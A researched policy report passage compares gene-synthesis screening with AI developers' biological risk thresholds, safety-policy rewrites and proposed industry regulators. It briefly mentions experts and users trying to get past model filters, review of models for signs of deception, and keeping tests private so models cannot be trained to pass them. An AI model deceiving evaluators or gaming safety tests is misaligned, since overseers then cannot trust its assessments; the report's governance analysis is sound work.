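*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that companies' systems flag about 5 percent of orders and that reviewing one flag can take several hours. If a review takes three hours and the expert costs $100 an hour, each flag costs $300 to review, or an average of $15 per order. Maurer put the average order at $10,000 around 2009, and $15 is trivial at that price. But it is 15 percent of a $100 order, and a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less.

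Actual costs vary, but screening has come to take up a growing share of the cost of making DNA. In *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, Diggans and Leproust (2019) write that this happens because the cost of screening stays relatively fixed while the price of DNA falls. Both worked at Twist Bioscience, a large synthesis company and IGSC member with direct experience of the problem. They concluded that for companies with thin margins or low volumes, the economics "strongly dis-incentivize screening", even with the consortium's help.

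Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 organisations in late 2023 for *Screening State of Play*. Most of the established companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) said screening took noticeable time and money, often more time than money, but many thought this reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous. Seven organisations passed at least some of the expense on to customers. The sample leans towards companies that had already accepted the burden of screening, and firms that skip screening to save money have little reason to discuss it with researchers. Kane and Parker contacted 56 organisations, and of the 18 that took part, 14 were IGSC members and another was the consortium itself.

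### How much DNA do companies actually screen?

Nobody knows how well the gene synthesis industry has policed itself. EBRC noted in 2022 that the true percentage of DNA that was screened was unknown. The usual figure of 80 percent began as the founding companies' estimate of their own share of capacity. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites expert estimates that 20 percent of orders go unscreened. This may be the same figure subtracted from 100, in which case it rests on the assumption that every member screens all its orders and no other company screens any.

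The consortium had five members in 2009 and 23 in 2022. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, counts 36, with a combined market share still at about 80 percent. Membership has grown sevenfold, but the share of the market outside the consortium has not visibly shrunk. Mergers and new companies may explain some of this, and the estimates do not all measure the same thing. Still, the industry is far larger than in 2009, so the same one-fifth share now means much more DNA from companies that never agreed to the protocol.

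Membership doesn't guarantee uniform screening either. Of the IGSC organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed, only six used the protocol's 200-letter minimum. The others went further than the protocol required, either screening everything or setting limits between 20 and 60 letters. But of the seven organisations that made short single strands, three did not screen them at all.

Checks on whether the screening worked were less consistent. Only seven organisations evaluated their procedures regularly or at random, typically by running sequences the system should catch or by asking a trusted outsider to try to get past it. Some of the others said that automation made evaluation unnecessary. That is a poor reason, because an automated system can repeat the same mistake on every order, as VH Bio's test might have done in 2006. The authorities also audited one German provider regularly and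 without notice.

The IGSC tests companies before they join, using a set of sequences that their systems must classify correctly. EBRC found that it required no retesting afterwards. The defeat of the German code probably mattered most here, because its annual certification and fake orders would have given the consortium some evidence about what members did after they joined. Diggans and Leproust were still recommending regular outside tests ten years later.

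Independent tests of compliance are rare. In the best-known one, 36 of 38 DNA providers filled orders meant to test whether their screening would stop them, according to Esvelt's (2024) testimony to a US Senate committee. That total does not separate IGSC members from other firms, so it can't be used to measure how much membership helped. But since only two providers refused, membership cannot have made a large difference unless very few of the 38 were members.

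Kane and Parker worried most about reporting to the police. Very few of the organisations had defined procedures for it, and some were unsure whom to tell, even though the first consortium had worked out a reporting channel with the FBI 16 years earlier. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a staff paper from a US advisory body, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, also says that no codified mechanism exists for alerting officials. Companies also have a commercial reason to hesitate before reporting an order, because customers expect confidentiality.

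Some evidence is more favourable. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance with the US guidance was pervasive. Screening can also be useful without catching a terrorist, because it may deter people from trying. By 2010 Blue Heron had flagged many pathogen sequences but had not identified any malicious customers. That is good news about the customers, but it is consistent with either strong or weak screening.

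### The search for a common baseline

By the early 2020s, the main obstacle to wider screening was practical. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, point out that the IGSC protocol is a set of practices rather than a tool that companies can install. The consortium claimed to cover four-fifths of a market worth billions of dollars, but it had no full-time employees and no funding to maintain its pathogen database. Like its predecessor, it still relied largely on its members' spare time.

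The US government had paid for better screening software, but foreign companies were reluctant or unable to use it because of export controls and the software's links to defence and intelligence agencies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, worked on the problem with the World Economic Forum. In 2020 NTI brought together experts from industry, universities, philanthropy and international organisations on four continents to design free, open-source software called the Common Mechanism. A new organisation in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), took over the software in February 2024. Several people who wrote the paper worked for NTI or IBBIS, so their confidence in the tool is not independent evidence that it works.

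The Common Mechanism screens sequences of 50 letters or more in three stages. It looks for known toxins and disease-causing genes, then for best matches to regulated organisms, and finally clears ordinary genes that regulated bacteria share with harmless ones. A company runs it on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send customers' sequences to anyone else. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, keeps sequences confidential by encrypting both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them.

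The Common Mechanism's designers limited its starting database to sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, to keep false alarms low. Some careful companies screen for more than this, and the 2023 guidance recommends doing so. The limit is reasonable if the aim is to win over companies that don't screen at all. But if buyers or governments came to treat this baseline as sufficient, stricter companies could have a reason to screen less, which is the effect Maurer feared from the 2009 guidance.

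In March 2024 ISO, a formal standards body, published ISO 20688-2, a standard for producing synthetic genes and genomes and controlling their quality. It covers products of up to 10 million base pairs (ISO 2024) and, according to Berman, includes a voluntary screening protocol. ISO's procedures gave people outside the big suppliers more chance to object than they had in 2009. Berman still judges both the ISO standard and the IGSC protocol inadequate, because companies adopt them unevenly and nobody enforces them.

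In January 2025, IBBIS began consulting on a new consortium on screening standards. The consortium is drafting recommendations to strengthen the existing standards and hopes to offer policymakers harmonised guidance later. It has no more power than the IGSC to make companies comply, although IBBIS, which hosts it, does not sell DNA.

Better tests may improve screening more than another written standard would. An IGSC working group has been developing a common set of test sequences, which would let companies compare the accuracy of their systems. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that this is difficult because biological risks vary widely and definitions of risk are ambiguous, so experts must first agree on the right answers. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to test providers in 2024 and 2025 by placing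 orders with them. The tests would cover customer checks and follow-up as well as software. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, supported the project. A philanthropic funder has no sales to lose from a bad result, but it can stop paying at any time.

### Whose standards rose?

The IGSC probably did more to stop standards from falling than to raise them. In 2009 most of the large companies already screened orders and had people review the matches, and the IGSC's protocol put these practices in writing. Before the protocol existed, the two biggest suppliers had been ready to drop expert review. Once all five founders had publicly committed to expert review, none could drop it to save money without breaking the agreement. This was a real achievement for a voluntary body, at a time when the official guidance would have allowed the companies to do less.

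New companies may have gained the most from the IGSC. All four new organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed had joined before they finished building their screening systems, and most planned to screen shorter sequences than the protocol required. Membership gives a start-up with no biosecurity staff a ready-made procedure and advice from experienced members, and it reassures large customers. In 2022, a proposed California law would have required state university campuses to buy synthetic DNA only from IGSC members.

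The smaller companies that such a rule would affect have little influence over the protocol. Berman reports that only firms above a $5 million threshold can vote in the consortium, much as smaller suppliers feared when the five founders wrote the first version without them. The large companies might equally set strict rules or lax ones, since they can spread the cost of screening over more orders. Either way, the firms with the thinnest margins, which have the strongest reason not to screen, have no vote on how much screening they must pay for.

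The IGSC changed almost nothing for companies that stayed outside it, and its members' refusals may even send those companies business. A person looking for dangerous DNA needs only one willing supplier, so the public's protection depends heavily on the least careful company in the market.

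## What do AI companies' risk thresholds say, and who decides how much risk is acceptable?

AI developers' safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities, such as coaching a novice through producing a virus. Developers have no list of dangerous sequences to check a new model against. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

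### Two kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two kinds of threshold that the industry body's members apply in sequence. The first is an enabling capability threshold, an ability that could lead to extreme harm if a company released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. The second is an acceptable training or deployment threshold, the standard the model must meet, with its safeguards in place, before the company releases it or trains it further.

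Suppose a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. It has crossed the enabling threshold, so the company adds a filter to block such conversations and asks experts to try to get past it. If they rarely succeed, the company may conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable and release the model. Because the company adds safeguards only after a model crosses the threshold, it doesn't have to build expensive ones for models too weak to need them.

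Companies describe the AI abilities that could enable harm in some detail but are much vaguer about how much remaining risk they would accept. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But unlike aviation and nuclear regulators, it doesn't specify what probability of such an incident would be too high.

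### The shared biological threshold

By May 2025, all six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum had biological thresholds, and the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identified the same core idea in each. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. Crossing it is a reason to assess the model further or add safeguards. The Forum did not treat it as proof of danger, because an attacker with good instructions still needs a laboratory and materials.

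This was a real convergence, but "significantly" has no agreed meaning. The Forum acknowledged that companies must decide for themselves what it means and that this makes their results hard to compare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, notes that OpenAI's version could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

The companies also used different baselines for what an attacker would have without the model. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Amazon used whatever research and tools were public at the time, and Meta included other companies' frontier models in its baseline. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's if it was far more helpful than the tools of 2021 and no better than a rival's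 latest model.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold, mainly about novices and known weapons, and a higher one, mainly about experts and new weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The main biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) are as follows, with Google DeepMind's trigger in its May 2025 wording:

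| Company and level | Ability that triggers it | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve existing protections, including filters, access controls, attack testing and security | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
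| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon, with harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
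| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a regulated or new one without human intervention | Safeguards during development as well | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Significantly assists an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release, and secure the model against theft | Internal governance bodies |

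Everyone in the last column answers to the company. Anthropic also requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, but only when a decision to go ahead rests largely on a comparison with competitors' models.

Anthropic has also promised less for its higher threshold than it thinks is needed. The same policy recommends that every developer whose model reaches the novel-weapons level have security roughly in line with a standard that RAND, a US research institute, designed to resist theft by states. Anthropic itself guarantees only protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to a wider range of uses.

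### How much risk, and how much is too much?

A capability threshold combines two questions: how much a model raises the chance of a biological attack, and how much of an increase people should tolerate. Experiments could in principle answer the first but not the second, which is a question of values. A company that reports "no significant uplift" may mean that the model hardly helps an attacker, or that it helps by an amount the company is willing to accept.

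The companies do not claim that science settles how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and says it aims to balance safety with innovation. The Frontier Model Forum states that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs requires public debate and suitable governance structures, but its members still make that decision themselves each time they release a model.

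The choice of baseline can reverse a company's decision about whether to release a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two groups a year try to make a certain pathogen and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. The company has decided not to release any model that adds more than 200 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths are the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the deaths per success.

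| Best tool available to the groups | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 1% | 200 |
| Models already on the market | 2.5% | 500 |
| The new model | 3% | 600 |

The new model adds 400 expected deaths compared with internet search, which is twice the limit, but 100 compared with models already on the market, which is half the limit. The company could block or approve the model by choosing the comparison, without changing the test results or the limit.

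There is a good argument for comparing a new model with those already on the market. If attackers can already use the existing models, withholding the new one prevents only 100 of the 600 expected deaths and delays any medical research the model would have helped with. But small increases in risk can add up across releases, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If five companies in turn each release a model that adds half a percentage point to an attack's chance of success, the chance rises from 2.5 to 5 percent and expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year. That is 800 more than with internet search, or four times the limit, even though no single release broke the rule.

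A fixed baseline prevents risk creep, but it could hold back a careful company while its competitors continue, and it gradually becomes outdated. Anthropic's lower threshold no longer includes a baseline year, although the higher one still refers to the best AI models of 2023.

Several companies' rules let them consider competitors' safeguards when setting their own. OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. These rules make careful companies' standards depend partly on the least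 careful developer, a problem that gene synthesis companies also have.

### From test results to a decision

Companies usually start with quick tests, such as sets of difficult biology questions, and then ask experts to probe the model. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without. The Forum advises companies to weigh all this evidence together, because a single result is rarely enough to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says that a model's failure on some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but passing them doesn't prove the model has it.

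The quick tests have become much less useful as models have improved. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February, it reported that its models passed most of these tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low. Passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, since answering questions about virology is different from helping someone grow a virus. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

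Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tried to address this problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory, either with help from AI models or with the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though chance could explain that gap too.

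The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous help, because only about nine people in the two groups completed the core tasks. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times it. In the invented example above, a threefold increase would break the limit. The trial also lasted only weeks, whereas Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed that an attacker might work for a year.

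The trial provides very little evidence about models released since then. Anthropic complains that laboratory trials in general take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company also says it supported an extensive laboratory trial, very probably this one. AI developers benefit from a finding of no uplift, so their funding is a reason for some caution, but random assignment and a preregistered plan made the result harder to bias.

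Anthropic has nevertheless had to judge whether its newer models cross these thresholds. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for non-novel weapons, in the model's September 2026 system card, a safety report that accompanies a release. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes a RAND report's lead author as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

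The November judgement is plausible, but outsiders would struggle to check it. A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold only if a team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist for the whole process, from designing an agent to spreading it. Nobody can ethically test that from start to finish. Evaluators need evidence about every step to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but weakness at one essential step is enough to show that it hasn't. Even honest evaluators will therefore tend to conclude that models have not yet reached a threshold of this form.

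### Precautions before the answer is clear

Companies have sometimes added protections before establishing that a model required them. Anthropic introduced its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was not certain that the model had reached the threshold for them. They include automatic filters for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic found the protections feasible at reasonable cost and has kept them for later models. It also added measures against novel weapons to Claude Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold.

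OpenAI similarly treats a model as having crossed a risk threshold when it can't rule out that it has. The clearest example is in cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that early tests of Astra, a model still in development, left OpenAI unable to rule out a Critical capability. The company had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated the testing environments and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

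Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones to have time to respond before a model reaches a dangerous level. In April 2026 it also added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not yet severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the update, notes that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks at the same time. However, if a model sets off an alert but the company judges it acceptably safe and still far from the main threshold, the company's response can include moving the alert threshold.

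These cases are evidence that frameworks change what companies do. OpenAI interrupted work on an important product because of its own rule, and did so within a day. But early precautions do less to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince governments and competitors to act, and it now concedes that its uncertainty made the case for joint action weak. A company that adds safeguards "just in case" protects people its users might harm, but it doesn't give regulators a clear finding to respond to.

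### When a company rewrites its own rule

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some revisions have tightened the policy. One in April 2026 allowed the Trust to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

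Other revisions brought the rule closer to what the company was already doing. In October 2024, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes, the company disclosed that it had missed its three-month deadline for one round of tests by three days. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from an employee stealing the model. Both explanations are reasonable, but the company had already missed the first requirement when it relaxed it, and would soon have had to meet the second.

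Anthropic has also changed the wording of its higher biological threshold. In May 2025, a model could have met it by substantially accelerating an existing weapons programme run by a state with moderate resources. Under the wording in force since May 2026, the model has to substitute for scarce specialists across the whole process. Anthropic said the revision would better track the threat that worried the company, and the new definition is more precise. The threshold also seems harder to reach, and the company has since judged new models against it.

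The most disputed change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed what most readers had taken as a promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The promise had always been conditional. In an analysis published with the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

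Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the strictest security levels alone, and that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive upgrade or a pause.

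Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. It also made two narrower promises to delay. One applies if it has a clear lead over its competitors, and the other if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind them. Both cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that crossed the novel-weapons threshold but not the AI research threshold would trigger neither promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

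Many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund were also concerned at first. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it required a sacrifice, and that a report in which the company admits to high risk and then defends the release will not get the same reaction. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their commitments without adding reports like its new ones. They write that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

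They ended up more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think an openly weaker commitment is better than a strong one that the company would abandon when it mattered. Karnofsky (2026) led the rewrite and helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one of their aims was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. Commitments could do that without being ironclad, as long as falling short would be embarrassing.

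Embarrassment did seem to work for ASL-3, a standard Anthropic credits with pushing it to build better filters. It works less well when the company can revise a standard before failing to meet it, though the reaction in February shows that revising also draws criticism. The collective action problem is real too, but the old exception already covered the case of a reckless competitor. The rewrite mainly changed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

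Outsiders still have limited means of checking the new reports. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The company's own officers, board or Trust decide whether a report meets the second condition. In October 2026 METR published a review of one section of a report.

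### Limits set by outsiders

If developers can't hold to a limit alone, someone else could set it for all of them. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough, because the public bears the risk. They note that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. They also doubt that industry bodies can provide that outside judgment, because these bodies get nearly all their money from the leading developers.

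Newman and colleagues cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures for reducing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Some added that such thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties set them. Hardly anyone has tried the measure, so the survey is stronger evidence that experts support it than that it works.

The same Berkeley group's *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that companies, governments, academics and civil society deliberate on the limits together, and that the limits include a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. In the invented example, if the limit is 200 expected deaths and the estimates could be too low by a factor of four, the company would have to stop at an estimate of 50. The researchers prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to exact ones later. But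 they deliberately don't draw red lines for intolerable outcomes or give definitive probabilities, so others would still have to make the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept.

Governments have offered to decide how much risk is acceptable. At the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to define intolerable risks, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds too. Anthropic now writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The companies and their critics are therefore closer on who should eventually decide than the arguments over the February rewrite suggest, and they disagree more about what a company owes the public until then.

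The developer could keep measuring uplift, because its access to the model helps with that, but deciding how many expected deaths are too many doesn't require such access. A public body could set that limit and the baseline, and the company would have to show, with someone checking its work, that a model stays within them. The main practical difficulty is that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to compare with such a limit.

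In RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, workshop participants recommended if-then thresholds, which tie precautions to specific, measurable signs of danger, even where nobody can calculate the full risk. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI tools built for biology. For each of several hazardous abilities, it links a threshold to a policy response and recommends steps policymakers can take before a tool reaches the threshold.

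Company frameworks mostly don't cover specialised biological tools. They apply to the general-purpose models of about a dozen developers. University laboratories and small firms also make specialised biological tools, often without a safety team or framework. Berke and colleagues found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools.

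## What bodies are AI companies building to set common standards?

AI developers each wrote their own safety framework, which helps explain why they chose different baselines for much the same biological threshold. Several are now trying to align their standards more closely. The Frontier Model Forum has published shared guidance since 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026, six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump.

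### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, a US tax category for business associations rather than charities. According to its *Our mission*, member fees fund it, and representatives of the members make up the board that oversees it. In their launch announcement, *Our purpose*, the founders promised an advisory board with varied backgrounds to help guide the Forum's strategy. The Forum mentions only the board of member representatives in its later account of its governance.

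The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company that wants to join to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The company must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety, disclose how it evaluates and reduces the risks, have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. The criteria don't specify what finding should cause a delay. The gene synthesis consortium asks for more in this respect, since its members have to follow a common protocol and pass a screening test before they join.

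For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This keeps the membership up to date, but the definition compares models with one another, so a model can lose its frontier status as better ones come out while remaining just as able to help someone grow a virus.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 12 issue briefs and four technical reports that the Forum had produced by September 2025. They cover subjects such as what a safety framework should contain, how to classify biological tests, and how much detail to publish about the results. Four of the briefs have "preliminary" in the title. The Forum also announced research grants from an AI Safety Fund in 2024 and an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It does not lobby, though it has sent the US government comments on draft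 guidance.

The Forum has three mandates: to identify good practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. None of them gives it power over its members. In 2025 the Forum pointed out that its members interpreted their shared biological threshold differently, but it could not tell them which interpretation to use. A body like this is probably well suited to working out how to run a test, but it is poorly suited to deciding how strict a rule should be, because any member that dislikes the decision can ignore it.

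### Hassabis's proposal for a supervised body

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to disable them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first. Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had found, and both now had a commercial reason to want predictable rules.

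On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to replace these improvised decisions. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator. Industry would provide most of the money and the federal government would supervise. Google had published a similar plan in June.

The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would voluntarily share it for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model's abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and look for signs of deception. The body would consult the developers when designing its first tests, but later write its own and keep them private so that no company could train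 a model to pass them. Once the process proved "effective and robust", passing could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on its board.

Thirty days leaves little time to test a model's biological capabilities. The randomised laboratory trial of mid-2025 models took weeks, not counting analysis, so reviewers would have to rely mostly on the quick tests that the best models now tend to pass. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would decide that the voluntary process had worked, and companies that did poorly in it would have little reason to hurry that decision. Because the "Frontier-class" benchmarks would rise as models improved, the scheme might stop covering a model that could help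 make a weapon simply because newer models were better. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body, a federal agency similar to the aviation regulator that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis hoped to have the body he proposed working before the end of the year, and a voluntary start would let testers learn from mistakes before the law set their methods. Amodei's agency would probably need an act of Congress, but companies could not opt out if they disliked its verdict.

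### The executive order that stalled

Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of its own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, would create an independent AI regulator similar to FINRA that answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bloomberg's report, which appears in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

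The SEC has more experience supervising private regulators than any other US agency. But Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Thomas, a law graduate who had proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April, would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models.

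The Trump administration drafted an executive order for a new AI regulator, but the order stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Accounts of why it stalled differ, and all rely on anonymous sources. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since officials may have lost interest after the executives attacked the order.

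This was the second such order to run into trouble in 2026. In May the White House postponed an earlier one, which would have created some oversight of powerful models but no licensing. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported, also from unnamed sources, that Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off, and that OpenAI had supported the order. Musk and Meta dispute that account. According to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Sacks had begun to worry the night before the planned signing that officials might later make a voluntary review compulsory. Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that it gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

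After the second order stalled, the White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If so, their turn to self-regulation was not simply an escape from oversight. All three had also published proposals for federal rules in June.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

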